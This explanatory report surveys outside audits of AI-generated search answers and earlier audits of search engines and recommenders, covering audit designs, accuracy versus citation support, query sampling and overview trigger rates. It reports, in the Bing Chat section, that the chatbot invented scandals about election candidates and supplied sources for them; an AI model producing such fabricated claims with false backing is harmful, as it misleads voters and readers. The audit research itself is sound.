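# Auditing AI-generated search answers at population scale

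## What is an AI search answer, and what is an outside audit of one?

An AI search answer is text written in reply to a search by a language model, a program trained to produce writing. It usually comes with links to web pages. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity all offer such answers, and Google puts its own at the top of the ordinary results page without users requesting them. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) reports that Google handles about 16 billion searches a day, so even if only a small share of them produce an AI answer, a very large number of people read one. The companies publish little about how often these answers are wrong, slanted or open to tampering, so researchers who want to know have to run searches themselves, save the answers and check them. This kind of study is an outside audit, a systematic test of a system by people who do not work for its owner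 and see only its outputs.

### From a search to an answer

Google's guide for site owners, *Optimizing your website for generative AI features on Google Search*, illustrates the process with the search "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds". Google's software first determines whether to show an answer. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), an answer should appear where it adds something to the ordinary results and the company has high confidence in its quality. Google tries to keep answers off highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics, and may withhold them on breaking news. It also tries to withhold them in "data voids", which are unusual searches for which the web has little good material. Google does not publish the thresholds or the list of topics (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*), so outsiders can learn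 them only by running many searches and counting how often answers appear. The lawn search is likely to produce an answer, since 84% of searches beginning with "how" did so in Xu and colleagues' crawl of trending US searches, compared with 14% of all searches in the crawl.

Next, Google's ranking systems retrieve pages from its index, the company's stored catalogue of the web. They look for pages that match the words the person typed and also related searches that the model generates, a technique Google calls query fan-out. For the lawn, the extra searches might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". An answer can therefore draw on pages that match searches the user never made. A page can be retrieved only if it is in the index and eligible to appear with a snippet of its text, and if its site is included in the AI features through Search Console, Google's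 dashboard for site owners.

A customised version of Gemini, Google's family of language models, then writes a summary from the retrieved material. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding. Without it, a model has only the patterns it learned in training, which may be out of date. Grounding supplies fresh text, but the summary can still be wrong in many ways. The model may combine two pages about different things, drop the condition that made a piece of advice safe, or accurately repeat a page that is itself wrong.

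Finally, the system attaches links. Xu and colleagues counted a median of eight per answer. Some links include a fragment of text that makes the browser jump to a particular passage, which is the best indication outsiders have of which sentence Google meant as evidence. Outsiders can't see whether the model took a claim from the page linked beside it.

A ranked list leaves more of this work to the reader. Google chooses the order, which matters a great deal, but the person with the weedy lawn decides whether to open the university gardening page, the herbicide maker's page or the forum thread, and can see that the three disagree. An AI search answer merges them into one text, which may hide the disagreement. The links are still there, but fewer people use them. Aral and colleagues cite a Pew analysis from July 2025 in which users clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits when a summary appeared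 and 15% when none did. That comparison alone proves little, since summaries may appear mostly on searches that need no click. But Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment, which rules out that explanation, and it found that the answers cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%.

### The products and their reach

Google's AI Overviews are answers that appear on the ordinary results page without the user requesting them. Google said in July 2025 that they reached more than 2 billion people, and Xu and colleagues say the number has since grown. Aral and colleagues ran the same searches from 243 countries and territories in both 2024 and 2025, and found overviews in 7 of them the first year and 229 the second. Users cannot switch the feature off, according to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, though after each search they can choose a "Web" filter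 that leaves only text links. People who open a chatbot know what kind of system is answering them, but Xu and colleagues suspect that many people who read an overview do not.

AI Mode is Google's conversational version. It began in March 2025 as an opt-in experiment with its own tab, takes follow-up questions, and answers many searches for which no overview would appear. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, reported that it had more than a billion monthly users. Kanchwala, in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*, reports that its queries are about three times as long as traditional searches. According to a Google engineer's account in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On AI Overviews & AI Mode Being Isolated Systems (Or Not)*, overviews sit on top of the old retrieval and ranking system, while AI Mode draws on search but has its own newer platform. Google expects the two to give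 different text and links for the same query, so a finding about one does not carry over to the other.

Overviews and AI Mode have become harder to tell apart. By July 2026, Pichai said, Google had joined them into one search experience. On a phone, a reader can now expand an overview, type a follow-up and continue in AI Mode, which keeps the context of the earlier search. An audit that saves only the first overview misses what the reader sees after that.

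ChatGPT Search is the web-search function of OpenAI's chatbot. Users go to it deliberately, and the same conversation may mix text drawn from web pages with text the model produced from training alone. Microsoft shows answers from its Copilot assistant in the results of its search engine, Bing, which makes them the closest equivalent to Google's overviews. Perplexity is a stand-alone service built around cited answers. Comparable audience figures for these three as search tools are scarce. The closest figure is a Comscore estimate, reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026), that ChatGPT's share of US prompts across seven AI assistants fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June, while the share of Gemini, Google's own chatbot, rose from 17% to 30%. Those shares cover every kind of prompt, including homework and computer code, and Comscore gave no margins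 of error. The Gemini app, which passed a billion monthly users in October 2026, is a separate product from AI Mode, although both run on Gemini models.

### What makes an audit "outside"

Companies also test these products, with far better access than outside auditors have. Google describes using human quality raters, side-by-side comparisons of results, and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad output. It also collects complaints from users. Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features* explains to website owners how the company chooses links and checks that they are accurate. Google's staff can look at real searches and test changes before anyone else sees them.

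In its 2025 document, Google reports "major gains" in factuality without giving a number, a set of test questions or a grading rule, and says that overviews generally don't "hallucinate" (invent claims) in the way other language-model products might. On its help page, Google warns that overviews "can and will make mistakes". Both statements can be true, but a reader can't tell from them whether the error rate is one in ten or one in ten thousand. Outside auditors can publish their searches, saved answers and grading rules so that other people can challenge the result.

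A benchmark, unlike an audit, is a fixed set of questions, usually with known answers, that researchers put directly to a language model. If the model has no search engine attached, the benchmark measures only what the model can do alone. It leaves out the choice of when to answer, the retrieved pages and the links, any of which can make the result better or worse. A model might correctly identify which weedkillers harm grass when asked directly, but still write bad advice in a search answer because the top-ranked page was bad. An audit tests the whole product as the public sees it, on the days the auditors check.

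An outside auditor sees only outputs, which makes it hard to tell why they change. Aral and colleagues ran an identical set of searches in 2024 and 2025, and the share of Covid searches that returned an AI answer rose from 1% to 66%. Only repeated outside measurement revealed this rise. They link it to the change of US president and the new administration's stance on moderating health misinformation. That may be right, but the same rise would have appeared if Google had introduced a newer model that it trusted more on medical questions. Saved answers alone can't show which explanation is correct, however many are collected.

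### Accuracy, support, bias and manipulation

Auditors can check four properties of an answer, and a good result on one says little about the others.

Accuracy is whether the claims in an answer are true, and support is whether the pages it cites contain those claims. Newspaper reports of audits often conflate the two, but a claim can easily have one without the other. Suppose an answer to the lawn question includes the sentence "glyphosate kills grass as well as weeds", with a link to a page about mowing height. The sentence is true, but the cited page doesn't support it. If the answer instead includes "glyphosate is safe to spray over the whole lawn", with a link to a blog post that makes that claim, the sentence is supported but false. A gardener who checks the link will then become more confident in a false claim.

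Xu and colleagues split each overview into atomic claims, meaning single factual statements that a checker can test alone, and checked whether the cited pages supported each one. One overview described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, but the cited source contradicted this, describing a loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Another said that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on AXS, a ticketing site, but none of the cited pages mentioned AXS. That claim may well be true, but it counts as unsupported because a reader following the links could not confirm it. In all, 11% of the claims failed, mostly because the cited pages omitted the information, as in the Coachella example. The 11% is therefore not the share of claims that are false, and some of the other 89% may be false too.

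Bias is a systematic lean towards certain sources, products or political views. In the lawn example, an auditor might count how often answers recommend chemicals over hand-weeding, or cite shops over university gardening services. The auditor needs a baseline to judge whether such a count shows bias, and the choice of baseline is open to dispute. Comparing the same answers with the ordinary results for that search, with expert opinion, or with an even split might lead to three different conclusions.

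Susceptibility to manipulation is how easily an outsider can change what the answers contain by putting pages online for that purpose. For example, a herbicide maker might publish thirty pages of favorable reviews and falsely present them as independent. To measure the effect, an auditor has to compare answers with and without the planted pages, which usually requires an experiment. Answers that are accurate today may be very easy to corrupt, especially on obscure subjects where a few new pages make up most of what there is to retrieve.

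### Why population scale changes the question

A fault that occurs once in 20,000 answers matters little to one person deciding whether to trust a search tool, but it matters more across a population. If just one in ten of Google's 16 billion daily searches produced an overview, a fault at that rate would appear 80,000 times a day.

A rare fault would also be easy to miss. Xu and colleagues collected 7,583 overviews, a large sample for an outside team. If faults occurred independently at a rate of one in 20,000 answers, that sample would have about a 68% chance of containing none. Auditors would need roughly 60,000 answers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A clean result from a few hundred searches can rule out common faults, but it provides almost no evidence about rare ones.

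How much harm a fault does depends on four things: how often the answer appears, how often it is faulty, how grave the fault is, and whether people act on it. As a first approximation they multiply:

expected harm = answers shown × share faulty × share of readers who act × damage per case

In the lawn example, if 100,000 people a month run the search and 84% of them get an answer, the rate Xu and colleagues found for "how" searches, that is 84,000 answers a month. All the other rates and the number of searches are invented. If one answer in 200 recommends spraying glyphosate over the whole lawn, 420 people a month read that advice, and if a tenth of them follow it, 42 lawns die. If one answer in 20,000 recommends a home-made weedkiller of bleach and vinegar, which gives off chlorine gas, about four people a month read it, and at the same rate about five a year mix it. By error rate alone,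 the first fault is a hundred times bigger, but most people would rather have the 500 dead lawns a year than the five poisonings.

The multiplication is crude, partly because faults are not spread evenly. People who type the same search tend to get similar text, so one bad answer to a popular question can reach more readers than a thousand bad answers to rarely asked questions. The total therefore has to be calculated search by search, weighting each search by how many people make it.

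The factors also affect one another. Google's advice to glue cheese onto pizza was so absurd that few readers are likely to have followed it. Aral and colleagues describe a far more believable error, in which an overview said that women who had had abortions faced higher risks of infection and haemorrhage, when the study behind it had found those higher risks in women who had not. Nothing in that text would make a reader suspect a mistake. The links may not help either, because in a large experiment that Aral and colleagues cite, adding references to AI search answers made people trust the answers more, even when the references were wrong or invented.

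## What did earlier audits of search engines and recommender systems find?

Researchers began auditing search engines and recommender systems (software that picks the next video or post a person sees) more than a decade before AI Overviews appeared. Most studied politics, especially whether Google, YouTube or Facebook confined people to views they already held or pushed them towards extremes. Several early findings were alarming, but other teams that collected the evidence differently found smaller effects. Auditors of AI search answers now use methods that came out of those disputes.

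### Five audit designs

The word "audit" comes from studies that economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a common later version, researchers send employers equivalent CVs, some under the name Emily and some under the name Lakisha, and compare the replies. They assign the names at random, so a consistent gap points to discrimination. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed testing internet platforms in much the same way.

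SABRE, the flight-booking system that American Airlines ran for travel agents, was an early precedent for concerns about biased rankings. It often listed an American flight first even when the flight was much longer and more expensive than the alternatives. The airline's president told Congress that the company had built the system to favour its own flights. In 1984 US regulators required booking systems to disclose how they ordered flights.

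Sandvig and colleagues call that kind of inspection a code audit and doubted it would work on a modern platform. Companies treat ranking code as a trade secret, and publishing it would help spammers. Even with the code, nobody could predict what a particular user would see without that user's data. The problem is worse for language models, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers learned in training that no one can read as rules.

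A user survey asks people what they searched for and what they saw, without examining the platform's code. People forget, and they give answers that make them look good. A browser plug-in can record the pages instead, as Sandvig and colleagues suggested, and several of the best later audits used one. But the auditor still doesn't control what people search for. If poorer people get worse results, the platform may be treating them differently, or they may be typing different searches.

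In a scraping audit, a program sends the platform many requests and saves the responses, without imitating an ordinary user. In a sock puppet audit, automated accounts or browsers imitate users with chosen traits, so the auditor can change one trait and keep the rest the same, as with Emily and Lakisha. This gives the auditor a lot of control, but it involves deceiving the platform, and Sandvig and colleagues feared that it would break US computer-crime law. They preferred a crowdsourced audit, in which researchers recruit large numbers of real people to run set searches and send back the results.

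### How much do search results differ between people?

The activist Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble" for the worry that personalised software shows people only what it predicts they want. Pariser found that during the Egyptian revolution, some people who searched for "Tahrir Square" got news of the protests while others got travel agencies, but this example didn't show how often such differences occurred. Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues set out to measure that in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017), which adds Bing and DuckDuckGo to the first results they published in 2013.

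Two people can get different search results for reasons unrelated to who they are. Google constantly updates its index, may hold slightly different versions of it in different data centres, and tests changes on only some users. One search can also affect the next. When a computer in Boston searched for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters, it got results about shops in Hawaii as well as the one in Boston. Hannák and colleagues called this carry-over and treated it as noise to remove, but in AI Mode it is intended, because each follow-up builds on the earlier conversation.

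Hannák and colleagues found that personalisation changed 11.7% of results for 200 Google users and 15.8% for 100 Bing users, after controlling for noise, time and location. It affected lower-ranked results more than those at the top. To find the cause, they created accounts that differed in one respect at a time, such as profile details, browser, search history or past clicks, and ran 120 searches from them. Only being logged in and the computer's location made a measurable difference.

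It is odd that search history had no effect, given how much the real users' results varied. The invented accounts may have had too little history for Google to act on, since a script can imitate only a small part of a real person's years of searches and clicks. An auditor who used only the invented accounts could have wrongly concluded that a person's history hardly matters.

Robertson, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search*, moved the test onto real people's computers. They recruited 187 people after Donald Trump's inauguration and had them install a browser extension. A companion paper from the same year, *Auditing the Personalization and Composition*, describes how the extension ran 105 political searches, each simultaneously in an ordinary window and an incognito window, so that the results could be compared for each participant. The researchers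 measured websites' political lean by how Democrats and Republicans shared them on Twitter. They found little evidence of a filter bubble, but they had chosen the searches themselves. Democrats and Republicans may rarely type the same words, and so see different results even if Google would return much the same page to both for the same search.

A later extension saved the results of people's own searches. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2023), in *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed*, compared the news sites that Google showed people with the ones they clicked on and the ones they visited anywhere on the web. The data, according to Northeastern University, cover 275 participants around the 2018 US election and 418 around the 2020 one. The preprint, *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022), gives the gap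 between strong Republicans and strong Democrats on a scale from −1 (only Democrats share the site) to +1 (only Republicans do):

| | Shown by Google | Clicked in Google | Visited anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.062 | 0.106 | 0.206 |
| 2020 | 0.037 | 0.096 | 0.134 |

The 2020 gap in what Google showed was small, roughly the distance between *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*, and differences in age, other demographics and the wording of searches largely explained it. Strong Republicans also visited more unreliable news sites than strong Democrats did, although Google had not shown them more. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) similarly found that news sites drew a more politically mixed audience through Google than without it.

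The finding that users' choices matter more than Google's may not apply to AI search answers, which give readers less to choose from. A study of clicks would also miss much of what readers read in those answers.

### YouTube and the invented viewer

The argument over YouTube lasted longer because different methods gave different answers. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) processed more than 72 million comments on 349 channels, ranging from mainstream media to the white-nationalist alt-right. They found that commenters consistently moved from milder channels to more extreme ones. The comments don't show why people moved, so the finding fits the popular view that YouTube radicalises people without confirming it.

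Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, used a panel of 309,813 Americans to study what people watched from 2016 to 2019. Far-right videos had a small audience, people who watched them tended to visit similar sites elsewhere online, and viewing did not become more extreme as a session went on. The panel data included the pages people opened but not the recommendations beside them, so YouTube could have been recommending extreme videos that most people ignored.

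For *YouTube Regrets* (2021), Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, asked users to report videos they regretted watching. The 37,380 volunteers who installed its RegretsReporter extension flagged 3,362 videos. Recommended videos made up 71% of the reports, but according to the same document, recommendations account for about 70% of all viewing time on YouTube, so 71% is close to what one would expect if recommended videos were no worse than the rest. Better evidence is that volunteers were 40% more likely to report a recommended video than one they had searched for. Research assistants judged that only 12.2% of the reported videos should not be on YouTube or should not be recommended. Crowdsourced reports are useful for finding problems that no researcher thought to look for, such as a sexualised parody of *Toy Story*, but they are a poor measure of how common those problems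 are.

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, recorded what 1,181 Americans watched and were recommended on YouTube in the second half of 2020. They also defined "rabbit hole" precisely, and fewer visits qualified with each condition they added. People followed a recommendation to an "alternative" or extremist channel in 0.17% of all video visits. Counting only moves to a more extreme type of channel reduced this to 0.07%. Leaving out people who already subscribed to the channel reduced it to 0.02%, and leaving out subscribers to any channel of that type reduced it to 0.01%, spread over 3% of participants. Most of the audience for these videos had gone looking for them, although 0.01% of visits to a site as large as YouTube is still a lot of visits.

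Sock-puppet audits at first reported more worrying results. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022) used 100,000 sock puppets trained on political videos and reported that YouTube directed users to "increasingly radical content". The journal version, *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023), made a weaker claim. YouTube mostly recommended videos that matched a puppet's politics, but as the most right-wing puppets followed one recommendation after another, the average slant of matching videos rose only from 0.77 to 0.79 on a scale that ends at 1. Conspiratorial, extremist and other problematic channels never exceeded 2.5% of recommendations, but their share grew as puppets followed more recommendations, and more than 32% of puppets encountered at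 least one.

These puppets watched YouTube in an unusual way. Each watched 100 political videos for 30 seconds apiece, then accepted whatever came next. Americans in the 2016–2019 panel spent only 11% of their YouTube time on news of any kind. Puppets can show what YouTube would recommend to someone who watches this way, but not whether such people exist.

There is a deeper problem, which more realistic puppets would not solve on their own. If a puppet ends up watching partisan videos, the recommender looks guilty, but a real person with the same history might have chosen something more partisan without any help. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, built that comparison. They took the viewing histories of 125 real people and had four bots watch the same 60 videos from each history, so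 that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The others followed recommendations, either by always taking the top suggestion or by picking at random from the sidebar or the homepage. The user's part is then a subtraction:

user's part = partisanship of the person's videos − partisanship of the recommendation-following bot's videos

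Suppose the person's videos average 0.20 and the bot's average 0.12 (invented figures). The difference, 0.08, is the user's part, because the person chose more partisan videos than YouTube would have supplied. A negative difference would mean that YouTube was pulling the person towards more partisan videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found a positive difference on average. It was small for centrists and largest for heavy viewers of far-right videos, whom the recommendations pulled towards the middle. When a bot switched from far-right to moderate videos, far-right suggestions almost vanished from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though a few stayed on the homepage.

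This is the best design of the group, but the subtraction does not completely isolate preference. YouTube had recommended some of the real person's later videos, and years of earlier recommendations may have shaped the person's taste. The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

The reassuring studies that used data from 2020 onwards did not test the version of YouTube's recommender that early critics saw. YouTube changed the recommender in 2019 and said the changes had cut viewing of borderline videos through recommendations by at least half. No one outside the company can run the old version again, so the early critics may have been right about it.

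### Experiments on social media feeds

Companies can run a cleaner experiment than any of these because they can randomly assign real users to different systems. When Twitter introduced a ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random group of users on a chronological one. Its own researchers, Ferenc Huszár and colleagues, later compared how far politicians' posts travelled in each feed. They reported in 2021 that ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries, but they could not establish why. Outsiders cannot assign users this way, so they cannot repeat the test on the feed that Twitter, now X, runs today.

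Meta let outside academics take part in experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared consenting users assigned to a chronological feed with users who kept the normal one. The chronological feed did not shift political attitudes, and neither did related experiments that cut reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* The normal Facebook feed also contained 40.9% less material from untrustworthy sources than the chronological one, so the ranking algorithm appeared to protect users from such material.

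But Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the normal feed was unusual during the experiment, because Meta made 63 emergency changes to it in that time to hold back false claims of election fraud. Using a separate set of Meta data, they found that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped the experiment.

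For every 100 units of untrustworthy material in the chronological feed, the altered feed contained about 59. Undoing a 24% drop gives a rough estimate of 78 for the ordinary feed, which would then have contained 22% less than the chronological feed instead of 41% less. This estimate assumes that the emergency changes caused the whole drop and were in force throughout, which nobody outside Meta can confirm. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently. Even so, the experiment compared a chronological feed with a temporary one, and its findings on attitudes have the same limitation.

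Random assignment on real accounts was very valuable to the academics, but Meta still controlled one side of the comparison. Bagchi and colleagues note that platforms do not register major changes in advance, as the researchers did with their experiment, and that a company could improve its system while it knew people were studying it. Their own criticism also depended on Meta, because it used a dataset that Facebook supplied and has not updated since 2022.

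Researchers can use a browser extension to test changes to a feed without the company's cooperation. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), volunteers installed an extension that intercepted X's "For You" feed before it reached the screen. X sent posts in batches of 35. The extension passed the text to the researchers' server, where a language model identified the political posts, and the server returned the batch in a new order. Moving hostile partisan posts up or down changed how warmly people felt about the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. This does not contradict the Meta result, because the researchers targeted one kind of post, while Guess and colleagues replaced the whole ranking. The extension worked only in Chrome and Edge, and it could rearrange only the posts that X had already chosen to send.

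### Bing Chat and the 2023 elections

In 2023 two non-profits, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, audited Bing Chat, which wrote its own answers using OpenAI's GPT-4 model and Bing's search results. Microsoft later renamed it Copilot. With the Swiss broadcasters SRF and RTS, AlgorithmWatch (2023) asked it about the October elections in Switzerland, Bavaria and Hesse. The questions covered candidates, polls and how to vote, and some asked whom to vote for. The team collected answers from 21 August to 2 October, and local experts checked more than 1,000 of them, according to AI Forensics' *Prompting Elections*.

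A third of Bing Chat's answers contained factual errors, though AlgorithmWatch's press release put the share at "nearly 30%". Some answers gave the wrong election date or named candidates from an earlier race. AlgorithmWatch reported that when the team asked on 12 September for the latest polls in Bavaria, Bing Chat put the Freie Wähler party at 4%, while the actual polls that day had it between 12% and 17%. Bing Chat also invented scandals about candidates and supplied sources for them, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft unable or unwilling to fix Bing Chat misinformation issues, says AlgorithmWatch* (2023). It often avoided the question, and its answers were inconsistent.

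Earlier audits of ranked results had mostly measured which sites appeared and in what order. Auditing Bing Chat meant deciding whether sentences were true, which required people who knew Hessian politics. The one-third figure is a share of the answers to questions that the auditors wrote, and voters may have asked easier or harder ones. It is still strong evidence that Bing Chat was unfit for answering election questions, because an election date is easy to look up and the auditors did not have to trick the system into getting it wrong.

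AlgorithmWatch later tested several chatbots before German state elections, sending questions to Google's Gemini through an API, a channel meant for software developers. AlgorithmWatch's *In the run-up to the German federal state elections* records a new objection from Google, that ordinary users reach Gemini through its app or website and that the answers could not be reproduced there. Google said that Gemini had blocked election questions as intended in its own tests. Google had an obvious interest in saying so, but AlgorithmWatch would have needed saved answers from the app to answer the objection.

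## Which searches should an audit run to represent what people see?

Google also criticized the choice of searches in Pew Research Center's 2025 study of clicks on AI answers. In MediaPost's *Google hits back at Pew report*, a Google spokesperson called them a "skewed query-set that is not representative of Search traffic". Only Google can check that, because nobody outside the company has the full log of what people search for. The log is commercially valuable and would be hard to release safely. When AOL published three months of searches in 2006, with numbers in place of users' names, reporters soon identified one user from her searches. Outside auditors therefore have to build a query sample, a set of searches that stands in for the log, and their results depend heavily on which searches they include.

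### Substitutes for the log

Google publishes a list of searches that are popular or rising fast. Xu and colleagues exported the US list daily for 40 days in spring 2026 and ran all 55,393 searches on it. The list is free and reflects what people want to know that day. But it leaves out rare searches and everyday ones, like how to boil an egg, that people make at about the same rate all year. It is also heavy on sport, with 28,446 sports searches in the study and only 278 about health.

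Other auditors use fixed question sets. Aral and colleagues drew 11,372 searches from nine public collections, but 89% came from just three: Google's Natural Questions, Microsoft's MS MARCO, and a set of questions from Quora, where people ask each other rather than a search engine. Fixed sets are very good for measuring how Google's behaviour changes, because a difference in results from one year to the next can't come from a change in what people ask. They are worse at showing what people see now, since an old collection has nothing about this year's medicines or elections, and most of these collections consist of neatly worded questions.

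Autocomplete suggestions are the endings that a search box offers while someone types. An auditor can type "can babies eat" followed by each letter of the alphabet and save Google's suggestions. This is an easy way to learn how people word their searches on a chosen subject. But the suggestions don't include how many people make each search, and Google removes many that are sexual, violent or dangerous, which would be especially useful to an auditor looking for harm.

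Companies that sell software to search marketers estimate how many times a month people search for each phrase. Auditors can weight searches by these keyword-tool volumes, but the companies don't fully disclose how they produce them, and the estimates are least reliable for rare phrases. Auditors also need to check how keywords were selected from such a database. For the press release *New Research: Google's AI Overviews Now Cost Websites 58% of Their Clicks*, Ahrefs, one of these companies, picked 150,000 keywords that had AI Overviews and 150,000 informational keywords that did not. This sample is reasonable for comparing clicks between the two groups, but it can't show how common overviews are, because Ahrefs fixed the proportion at half.

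The browsing records of a recruited panel come closest to the log. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used the March 2025 records of 900 US adults on a panel run by the polling company Ipsos. The records contained 68,879 distinct Google searches. Ipsos recruits panellists by drawing postal addresses at random, so the panel does not depend on volunteers who happen to see an advert. Pew also weighted the panellists to match the US adult population.

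Even so, a panel misses many searches. Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (2025) lists phone apps, work computers and any other unregistered device as gaps in its data. The panel also excludes households that had no internet service before Ipsos recruited them. Pew started with 1,254 people who had answered a survey in 2023, of whom 992 later agreed to share their browsing data and 900 were active that March. People who let a company track their phones may differ from those who refuse, and they may save their most embarrassing medical questions for another device. A sample of 68,879 searches is also small for auditing a single subject, such as drug doses for children.

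Pew did not see its panellists' results pages either. It had only their search terms, so it paid a scraping service to repeat the searches between 7 and 17 April. The delay probably had little effect on whether an overview appeared, since the outcome was the same 96% of the time when Xu and colleagues ran the same search on different days. But when both runs produced an overview, the text was identical in only 0.06% of cases. An auditor who repeats panellists' searches can therefore estimate fairly well how often they got an AI answer, but will be grading different text from what the panellists read.

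None of these samples suits chatbots very well. People send them longer, more conversational requests, many of which never lead to a web search. Similarweb, which estimates web traffic, reports in *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) that only 6.8% of US ChatGPT prompts got an answer with citations in May 2026, up from 1.6% in June 2025. The share was about 23% for travel and under 4% for professional services. An auditor who sends ChatGPT trending Google searches is testing it on requests its users may seldom make.

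### Weighting the groups

A sample doesn't have to resemble the log if the auditor knows how it differs. The auditor can divide searches into groups, measure each group separately, and then combine the results according to each group's share of real searches:

harmful answers per search = sum over groups of (share of real searches × trigger rate × harmful share of answers)

The trigger rate is the share of searches that produce an AI search answer. The auditor can measure the trigger rate and the harmful share by running searches and grading the answers. The auditor needs another source for the share of real searches, and a panel is usually the best one.

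Xu and colleagues' data show how much the share of questions in a sample affects the overall rate of overviews. They counted a search as a question if it began with one of 15 words, such as "how", "who" or "is". Questions produced an overview 64.7% of the time and other searches 9.5% of the time. The overall rate was 13.7% because questions made up 7.6% of the sample. If 20% of real searches were questions, the same two rates would give an overall rate of 20.5%.

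| | Trigger rate | Share of sample | Adds to overall rate | Adds if questions are 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 64.7% | 7.6% | 4.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Other searches | 9.5% | 92.4% | 8.8 points | 7.6 points |
| All searches | | 100% | 13.7% | 20.5% |

The effect on harm can be even larger. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is harmful when the search is a question and one in 5,000 when it is not (both figures are invented). With questions at 7.6% of searches, the formula gives 6.7 harmful answers per 100,000 searches. With questions at 20%, it gives 14.5. The trigger rate rises by half but the harm more than doubles, because in this example questions are more likely to trigger an answer and those answers are more likely to be harmful.

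The trigger rate also depends on how the auditor counts repeated searches. Some searches trended for days, and others appeared under two topics at once, so the 55,393 searches included only 32,608 different ones. When Xu and colleagues gave each different search equal weight, the trigger rate rose from 13.7% to 16.0%. Neither figure weights searches by how many people made them.

Reweighting also assumes that the searches in each group resemble the real searches they stand for. Trending searches that aren't questions are often just the names of teams or celebrities. "Lower back pain left side" isn't a question by Xu and colleagues' definition either, but it may be far more likely to produce an overview than a footballer's name. Correcting the share of questions would not correct the mix of searches among the non-questions.

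### Why published trigger rates disagree

Published estimates of how often Google searches trigger an AI Overview range from under 10% to over 90%. The clearest evidence that the choice of searches is responsible comes from *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026), which ran several kinds of search through the same collection service in December 2025. Overviews appeared for 51.5% of searches from ORCAS, a public collection of real searches from Microsoft's Bing, 94.6% of complex questions from a Reddit forum, 17.4% of shopping keywords and 8.1% of trending searches. The trending searches were run less than two weeks after the others, so growth in the feature can't explain much of the difference.

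| Source | When | Searches | Trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | March 2025, repeated in April | 68,879 made by a US panel | 18% |
| Aral and colleagues | August–September 2025 | 11,372 from fixed sets, run for the US | 67% |
| Grossman and colleagues | December 2025 | 5,000 from ORCAS | 51.5% |
| Grossman and colleagues | December 2025 | Trending | 8.1% |
| Xu and colleagues | March–April 2026 | 55,393 trending | 13.7% |
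| Similarweb | 2026 | Not described | 43% |

Wording accounts for part of the spread. In Pew's data, overviews appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word, 53% of searches of ten words or more, and 8% of searches of one or two words. But the subject of a question seems to matter more than its form. Grossman and colleagues cut 1,000 questions, such as "when was the first cell phone call made", down to keywords ("first cell phone call"). The trigger rate fell by only about 10 points, from 86.2% to 76.5%. In Xu and colleagues' data, the gap between questions and other searches is 55 points, so most of it probably comes from what people ask about when they write a question.

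The same reweighting can test how much of the gap between Aral and colleagues' high rates and Xu and colleagues' low one is explained by wording. Two-thirds of Aral and colleagues' searches were questions. In the seven countries that had overviews from 2024, overviews appeared in 2025 for 74% of questions, 45% of statements and 15% of navigational searches, in which the user is looking for a particular website. Those rates average about 60% across Aral and colleagues' mix of searches. Cutting the share of questions to 7.6%, while keeping the ratio of statements to navigational searches the same, would lower the average to about 37%, closing roughly half of the gap with Xu and colleagues' 13.7%.

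Much of the remaining gap may be due to news. Grossman and colleagues found overviews for 4.8% of searches that had begun trending in the previous five days and 12.7% of those that had been trending for longer. This fits Google's stated caution about breaking news. Because Pew collected results a week or more after its panellists searched, it may have recorded some overviews for news searches that the panellists never saw.

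Rates by topic are just as easy to misread. Xu and colleagues found overviews for 46.1% of searches about hobbies and leisure, 39.9% about science, 26.6% about health and 7.5% about politics. But Grossman and colleagues got an overview for 93.8% of their political searches, which asked what each member of Congress and each runner-up was known for. Those are full questions with settled answers, whereas Xu and colleagues searched for trending political news, so neither figure is a general trigger rate for politics. Some topic figures also rest on very little data, such as the 3.5% for beauty and fashion, which represents five overviews.

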